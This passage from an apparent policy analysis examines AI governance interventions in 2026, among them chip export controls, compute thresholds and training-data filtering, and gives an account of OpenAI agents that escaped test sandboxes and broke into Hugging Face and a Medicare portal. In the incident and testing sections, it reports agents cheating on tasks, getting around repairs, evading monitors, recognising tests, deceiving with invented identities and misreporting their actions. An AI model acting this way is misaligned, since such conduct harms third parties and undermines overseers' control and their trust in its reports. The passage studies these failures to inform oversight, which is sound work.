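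The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), installed chips may need a new authorisation if a data centre starts using them to serve restricted customers. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Enforcement depends on data centres knowing who ultimately owns each customer. They also need to know what customers do with the chips, because the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

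BIS also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Exports to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Most shipments to American-owned companies in the five new countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.

How strict a licence requirement is depends on the officials who grant the licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales of H200s to China faster. So the government was limiting how many H200s a Chinese company could rent in Malaysia while hurrying to let it buy them in China. Different parts of the government may have had different aims, since BIS said that the Treasury and the National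 Security Council had directed and written the new rule.

Rules can also go unenforced. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rescission also removed a control on exporting the weights of some advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

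### How much have chip controls slowed China?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. This suggests the controls had some effect, but doesn't show how large it was.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the four-month lag of open-weight models is a rough starting point for estimating how much the controls have delayed China. If Chinese developers would at best have caught up without the controls, the controls caused somewhere between none and all of that lag. If they would have taken the lead, the effect is larger than the lag.

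We can also compare the lag with the shortage of chips. If a developer's methods and compute each improve threefold a year, its training power grows ninefold a year and doubles in just under four months. A developer with half its rivals' compute would then trail them by about four months. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers found about 75% of their capacity in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of about five to one. These national totals are incomplete and don't show how much compute each company has. But if leading Chinese developers face a compute gap anywhere near that large, they are making up much of it in other ways, perhaps by using published research or training on the outputs of American models.

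None of this shows what would have happened without the controls. Chinese companies might have bought many more chips, or a worldwide shortage might have held them back anyway. The controls may also have pushed them to find more efficient methods. The lag of a country's best model also doesn't measure how many copies of it the country can run, which matters for deploying AI and for using it to speed up research. A chip shortage might reduce that number even if the lag stayed at four months.

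### Power and land

A data centre also needs a site and an electricity supply. When officials limit these, they usually do so because of strain on the grid, water use or local opposition, rather than what the models can do.

In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals. Such a pause stops only projects still waiting for approval. Because building takes so long, a project held up that August would not normally have opened until 2028 even had it been approved, so the pause could hardly affect models trained in 2027.

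When one place restricts data centres, companies can build them elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and many went across the strait to Johor in Malaysia. Malaysia is now on the BIS list of countries that might divert chips, and its trade minister says that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Singapore's restriction saved electricity there, but it mostly moved computing rather than limiting it. A company that can't get a grid connection can also install gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis.

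Cutting power might be more useful as an emergency brake. A 2025 Texas law requires new users drawing at least 75 megawatts to be able to cut their demand when the grid is about to fail. The equipment would work equally well in an AI emergency, but the law doesn't provide for one, and someone would have to know which building to switch off.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers need a way to decide which models to regulate, and compute is a convenient measure because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold, and must then test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶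 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

These thresholds determine who has to publish plans and report problems, but they don't forbid anything. It is too early to say whether these requirements have prevented any harm, because California's law has applied only since January 2026 and the Commission has had its powers only since August.

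Compute thresholds become outdated quickly. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could then be matched in two years with a ninth of that, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is far below California's threshold and only just above Europe's. A few weeks later, the compute needed would fall below Europe's threshold too.

A legislature could lower the threshold threefold every year to keep up. But chips also get cheaper, so the cost of training a model at the threshold would fall about fourfold a year, for example from $100 million to about $6 million in two years. The law would soon cover universities and small companies, and regulators would lose the advantage of dealing with only a few rich developers.

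A fixed threshold has the opposite fault if the aim is to regulate only frontier models. As companies spend more on training, more models cross 10²⁵ FLOP, including many well behind the best. The European Commission can partly address both problems because it may designate a model below the threshold, exempt one above it or change the threshold itself. Doing so requires assessing what models can do, which is slower and more open to dispute than counting operations.

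Training compute also misses some sources of capability. A small model can learn from a large one's answers, and a model can do better by reasoning for longer each time someone uses it. Compute thresholds are therefore useful for choosing which models to examine, but a model below the threshold may still need examination.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Refusals taught in post-training, by contrast, leave the knowledge in the weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away.

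In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data can keep a language model from learning dangerous biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on the same data with and without filtering. A list of terms first picked out documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, and a small language model then judged most of these in more detail. Filtering took less than 1% of the total compute. The models trained on filtered data did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

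The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of text) related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing post-training methods.

That is an impressive result, but the attack used little compute. The usual rule of six operations per weight per token puts it at about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly nine hours on one H100 at 40% of peak speed. A government could use far more. But it would still need the text, and collecting hundreds of millions of tokens on a specialised subject may be harder than renting the chip.

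The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore helps least with models that can browse, which need other protection as well.

Later tests had similar results. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that filtering had cut a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about weapons of mass destruction by a third, without noticeably harming its other abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering worked better on large models than on small ones, and for the largest it reduced medical ability as much as cutting the training compute 7,000-fold. Their models were far smaller than frontier models, but if the 7,000-fold effect held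 at the frontier, making up the difference would take about eight years of threefold annual improvements.

Filtering training data works for subjects that a developer can separate from the rest of the data, such as how to make a particular virus more dangerous. It works much less well for hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming. It also can't change weights that someone has already published.

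### The Hugging Face incident

Filtering would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which began with OpenAI's agents looking for ways to pass a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates:

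| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team notices both kinds of behaviour |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes the service to fail |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents get around the repairs the same day |
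| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The alert that exposed the whole affair came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Slow detection was only part of the problem, since an internal team had seen warning signs in May. The leaders who dealt with the failed service in July didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. They fixed what looked like a security fault and let the tests resume. Wierzbicki's advice to watch a process from inside depends on the people who see a problem being able to tell those who can stop it.

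OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were not active during these tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. The company had concentrated them on work it considered riskier.

The test also encouraged persistence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the answers by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had found the answers, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not. A way for agents to report that a task was impossible might have prevented some of this, and would have taken very little effort to add.

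### Pausing training

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs continued during the pause, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

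OpenAI used the time to isolate its training environments better and extend its monitoring. If the monitors flag a likely serious breach, staff now have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests, and it also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer.

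*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the upgrades OpenAI made after July as insufficient. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past the restrictions on internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot.

The response was much faster this time. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Nearly 90% of the loop delay therefore came after a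 person had begun reviewing the breach. A working stop mechanism would have saved hours, far more than the few minutes that faster monitors could have saved.

OpenAI abandoned that model and paused all training and tool use for its most capable models. This second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks the public couldn't tell whether the pause had ended.

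During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own training environment. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed them and now trains its frontier models on a stored copy of web pages, without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI hasn't said what improvements would justify restoring access.

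Both pauses have therefore ended, and both led to real changes. It is harder to judge whether the changes are sufficient. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, its new monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI ran this test itself, after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. The September alert is better evidence because nobody at OpenAI knew in advance what the agent would do.

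Outside checks have been less reassuring. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

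The pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a fifth of the four-month lag of open-weight models. The new monitoring may cause a longer delay, since OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the compute needed for the inference it covers. If all of OpenAI's work needed 20% more compute, and the work it could do with a given budget grew fourfold a year, the company would fall about seven weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. That is an upper estimate, but it suggests that permanent precautions can slow a developer more than a dramatic pause. It also suggests that a company can accept such a delay, at least if it doesn't expect a rival to use those seven weeks against it.

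### Safety cases

OpenAI paused after something had gone wrong. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies already write them. OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

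The run that went wrong on 20 September already had a safety case. It assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The model did reach the internet, and the monitors noticed. Because the assumptions were written down, OpenAI could see which part of the argument had failed and reconsider the rest without waiting for serious harm, although the safety case hadn't prevented the escape.

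A safety case that relies on several safeguards needs evidence that they don't fail together. Without that evidence, listing them can make the case look stronger than it is. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of escaping during a run, and the monitors have a 10% chance of failing. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.5%. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be able to hide from the monitors, and the weakness that METR and Redwood found would have helped it do so. In the worst case, every agent that escapes also avoids the monitors, and the chance of an unnoticed escape is 5%.

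A safety case also needs a reader willing to reject it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how, by November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. The reviewers it names are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An aircraft maker, by contrast, can't deliver a new airliner until a government regulator has certified the design.

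## Which interventions work between training and wide use?

The United States and the European Union do not require a finished AI model to have a certificate like an airliner's. Its developer decides when to sell it, to whom and with which features. The capability already exists at this stage, so interventions mostly affect who can use it, how soon, and how ready everyone else is.

| Intervention | What it acts on | What triggers it | How soon it takes effect | Evidence of an effect | Main leaks |
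|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer's decision | A finished model | Before release, if testers finish in time | One shelved model, some repairs | Models that recognise tests |
| Limited access | Which customers get which features | A dangerous capability | At once | Blocked features; attacks prevented unknown | Jailbreaks, internal use |
| Withholding a release | Everyone outside the company | A model below the company's standard | At once | A delay of weeks | Internal use, further training |
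| Keeping weights private | Copies of the model | The developer's policy | At once, but only before publication | The developer can still cut off access | Theft, rivals that publish |
| EU enforcement | Developers that sell in Europe | Incidents, complaints, missing documents | No order after four months | Requests for information | Models still in testing |
| State reporting and audit laws | What officials know | An incident or a scheduled check | Days to a year | None yet on outcomes | Incidents nobody notices |
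| Preparing society | The damage a capability can do | News of the capability | Days to years | Little that anyone has measured | Whoever doesn't prepare |

### What tests found in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It was AISI's hardest hacking test, and the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would breach it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

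Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, because a model that broke in 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of achieving them. AISI tested the models without the guardrails in the public versions, so customers may not be able to get the same result from GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI treats the result as a minimum for what the model can do.

Tests of how a model behaves are harder to interpret. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

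The same two models ranked in the opposite order in AISI's tests. AISI gave them simulated hacking exercises and counted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker corrupts software that the target relies on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive developers. It also sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

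Both results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI modelled its test on one incident, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of mistake without learning the general rule. Even 300 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1% in similar situations. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

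### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against covert actions, such as withholding information from a user or secretly doing badly on a task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions and that unawareness increased them, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

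A simple example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose two models never misbehave when they recognise a test, and otherwise act as they would in real use:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves in real use | 4% | 10% |
| Recognises a test | 50% | 90% |
| Misbehaviour that testers see | 2% | 1% |

The newer model looks twice as safe but misbehaves two and a half times as often. If testers knew that it recognised 90% of tests, they could correct for this by dividing 1% by the 10% of tests it missed, which gives 10%. But as recognition approaches 100%, small errors in the estimated recognition rate change the result a lot. If the model really recognised 95% of tests, the same 1% would imply that it misbehaves 20% of the time.

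Testers usually estimate how often a model recognises a test from what it writes while it reasons, but a model can recognise a test without writing so. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz thinks the earlier model was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without writing so. OpenAI also found the new model better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that testers should assume future Astra models always know when they are being tested. That goes a little beyond the evidence, but it is a sensible assumption for anyone deciding whether to rely on a good score.

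Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes a network is fake may attack it more freely than a real one, and AISI acknowledged that this could have influenced Astra's behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, a paper from August 2026, argues that the effect of awareness depends on the kind of test a model thinks it is taking. A model that thinks someone is measuring its capabilities is more likely to comply with a request. Testers who only try to reduce total awareness could therefore miss changes that matter.

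The problem also appears in smaller models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families. The researchers still found signs of awareness after rewriting the prompts, and they could change those signs by activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs.

Steering may offer a partial remedy. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code in a different style when it noticed a test. Steering made it write as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained an obvious sign of a test. The researchers knew how the model ordinarily behaved because they had trained it, but someone testing a new frontier model doesn't know this. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which a developer may not give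 to outsiders.

Developers can also make tests out of real work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating the model's use on the company's own coding tasks. Such tests should be harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they cover only the kinds of task that staff already give to models.

### Did the results change anyone's decision?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September despite AISI's findings. The system card published that day had a section on AISI's alignment tests, so OpenAI knew at least some of the results. AISI had tested the model without OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI may have judged that those safeguards were enough.

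Outside testing did change other decisions. OpenAI says it fixed weaknesses that METR and Redwood found. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to take legacy systems offline and treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

OpenAI's own tests led to the clearest change in a release. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it wouldn't. In tests, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, and it misreported its actions more often than its predecessor did. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

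The same model had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. If Jain is right, this fault is likely to recur, because customers pay for agents that persist.

OpenAI's decision to give up the planned launch of GPT-6.1 is good evidence that tests can matter. But OpenAI set the passing standard, ran the tests and judged the result. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That is uncomfortably similar to one of the faults that had stopped the GPT-6.1 launch. To know how much OpenAI had fixed, an outsider would need scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra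 on the same tests.

### What withholding leaves untouched

A developer can also release a model without some of its capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it, first to a limited set of organisations and, over the following days, to paying customers generally. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the released version did defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws but blocked the creation of exploits. OpenAI plans to give trusted users more of the model's capabilities through a programme called Daybreak.

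This kind of limit takes effect immediately, and OpenAI can tighten it later because the model runs on computers it controls. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6.2, adjusting what the new models would refuse after tests showed that they resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) less well than earlier models. Mowshowitz says this solved only part of the problem. Nobody knows how many attacks such limits have prevented, since attackers rarely report being refused.

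Shelving GPT-6.1 kept the whole model from customers, but only briefly. They had expected a new Astra in October and got one on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks late.

InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to use the base of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for more reinforcement learning and for new models in the GPT-6 series. A company that withholds a product can therefore still use what it learned and trained while making it. In principle, OpenAI could shelve every second model without slowing its progress.

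Keeping a model off the market does nothing to contain it inside the company, where its use can continue. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's staff had been using the GPT-6.2 models before release, under controls similar to those for customers. Internal use can also speed up AI research. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement and said it was the first model at that level it had deployed externally.

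Withholding a model also has a drawback for safety, because outsiders can't study it without access. A developer could reduce this problem by letting AISI or METR examine its shelved models.

### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to limit or withdraw it. Suppose 10,000 people download a model and the authorities delete 99.9% of the copies. Any one of the ten remaining owners can make 10,000 more. A licence can forbid dangerous uses, but the people most likely to cause harm are especially likely to ignore it.

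In the two-period example, being able to withdraw a technology was worth 9, more than the value of the best policy. A developer can keep that option for a while by selling access and publishing the weights only after six months of real use. However, some dangers may appear only when people modify the weights, and selling access wouldn't reveal those.

Testers therefore have to examine what a model could do after someone else modifies it. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible by training it further in biology and hacking. The modified model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish.

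This is the right kind of test, but comparing each new model with existing open models can let danger build up over many releases. If each of ten successive releases is 5% more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the tenth is 63% more dangerous than the model that preceded the first.

The *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed that filtering a model's training data survives later modification better than training the model to refuse. Filtering still can't stop a determined attacker who has the right documents. Defences outside the model don't depend on its weights. For example, a model can't exploit a security flaw that the target has already repaired, no matter how someone modifies the model.

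Governments can also restrict how people obtain the tools built from a model. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about such apps on their services. Like the American rule on payments to gambling sites, this pressures a few companies instead of millions of users. It won't stop someone running a published image model on a home computer, but it should make casual abuse less common.

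### Europe's first four months

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine for weak safeguards is €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide sales, whichever is higher (dpa, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 2026). Three per cent of yearly sales is about eleven days' revenue. A developer that expects to lose more than that by delaying a model might prefer to risk the fine, so the power to restrict access is probably the stronger threat.

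The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, sent its first requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on sale. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

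The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere were harder for the Commission to deal with, because the agents responsible were still in testing and some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

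On this reading, the law applies only after containment has failed, which is late for a law meant to prevent such failures. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who suggest another reading, in which the incidents count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This reading would give developers a reason to improve containment before an incident. A court may have to decide between the two readings.

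By December, the Commission had sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the answers. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. By then, nearly five months after the break-in, the Commission had not fined anyone or restricted a model. Its questions may have made developers more careful, but nobody has shown that yet.

### American reporting and audit laws

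New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California's SB 53 already requires reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery. But most kinds of critical incident it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so an agent that breaks into a website without hurting anyone may not qualify.

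Illinois has turned to audits with SB 315, which also has no enforcement record yet. A safety test examines a model, whereas an audit can check whether a company does what it promises in its safety documents. In July, for example, an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitors were inactive during its hacking tests. These audits have the usual weaknesses, such as auditors' dependence on the company for access and future work. A yearly audit could also examine controls built for a model that seven others have since overtaken, because the median leading model has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

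### Twelve weeks to report an intrusion

On 18 June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. That delay is more than two-thirds of the average open-weight lag of four months.

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of this delay. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and then reviewed what its models had done elsewhere. If that review uncovered the Medicare case, at least 32 of the 84 days passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed. A 72-hour deadline starting on 20 July would have produced a report on 23 July, 49 days sooner. If OpenAI found the case later in its review, the deadline would have saved less time.

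Deadlines that run from discovery also give developers a reason to monitor their agents less, since those that monitor closely will find more incidents and have to report them. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring monitoring as well as reporting, and by treating late discovery as a failure in itself.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had received reports of AI incidents but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

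Victims can sometimes report an incident before the developer knows its agents were involved. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. If there were one place to send such reports, and developers had to check their records against them promptly, a victim's report could start an investigation before the developer's own monitoring detected anything. The Straits Times reported that by October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them might have been able to tell OpenAI first.

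### Using the time before a capability spreads

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that controlling which systems people build becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses as well as bad ones. The paper proposes that society also adapt, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. Adaptation can help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Against hacking, for example, police can deter attackers, companies can repair flaws, and hospitals can keep backups that let them recover.

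Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, writes in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that only a few rich companies can reach a new AI capability at first, but others follow as the cost falls. She thinks stopping this spread would require increasingly intrusive control over who may use computers and for what. She would rather treat the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, as a warning period.

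The buffer for hacking looks like about half a year, since open-weight models have trailed by six to seven months there. If that lag holds, someone will publish a model with the hacking skill of GPT-6 Astra around March or April 2027. Here is how some preparations compare:

| Preparation | Rough time needed | Does it fit in half a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Installing an existing security update | Days or weeks | Yes |
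| Letting defenders use a new model to find and repair flaws | Weeks or months | Mostly |
| Replacing old computer systems | Months or years | Partly |
| Developing a new vaccine | 11 months for the first against COVID-19 | No |
| Passing a large new law | Years | No |

The table treats each preparation as a single job, but thousands of organisations have to do most of them separately. If they repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, about 1% are still vulnerable when the capability spreads after six and a half months. If halving the number takes a year, 69% are still vulnerable at that point. Even 1% of a million systems is 10,000 targets, so backups are still worth having.

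Half a year is also optimistic, because people waste some of it. When AISI reported on GPT-6.2 Astra, the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which could also break into the Zero Energy network, had been on sale for over two months, more than a third of its half-year buffer. Some attackers don't wait for an open model. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack put some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions out of action for days.

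Developers could lengthen the buffer without delaying anyone's access. Anthropic kept one recent model unreleased for at least three months after training. If a developer waited that long to release a new model but told the government about its capabilities as soon as training ended, the warning would lengthen from six and a half months to nine and a half. The warning would have to be specific enough for defenders to act on, and defenders would have to keep it from attackers.

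That still wouldn't be enough for the slower preparations. If a model helped people make a new pathogen, and open-weight models caught up in four months, a vaccine that took eleven months would arrive seven months late. Early warning from the developer would cut the delay by three months. To close the remaining four-month gap, vaccine development would have to be faster or rivals would have to take longer to catch up.

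## Can competing developers be slowed together?

A developer that pauses alone can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six months. The rival catches up after two months and then takes the lead. When the pause ends, the frontier is two months behind where it would have been, and the company that paused is four months behind its rival.

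Like a single company, a group of companies that pause together can delay the frontier by at most their lead over the best developer outside the group. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He also thought they were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). So one American company can usually delay the frontier by a few months at most, and all of them together by perhaps a year.

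Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. By his own figures, American companies could gain one year without China's cooperation, but they would need it to gain two.

### How rivals respond

The two-month figure assumes that the rival carries on exactly as before. It might speed up, because a pause gives it a chance to take the leader's customers. It might also slow down, because followers learn from the leader's research and train on its models' answers, and a leader that has stopped gives them nothing new to copy. Here is what a six-month pause by a company with a two-month lead would achieve in each case:

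| What the rival does | Delay to the frontier after six months |
|---|---|
| Carries on at the same pace | 2 months |
| Works a quarter faster | Half a month |
| Works a third faster | None |
| Slows by a third once it has nobody to copy | 3.3 months |
| Pauses for the same six months | Up to 6 months, depending on the next developer |

Nobody has measured these responses well. A rival that already uses every chip it can get would struggle to work a third faster, but the table shows that even a small speedup by rivals can cancel the effect of a pause.

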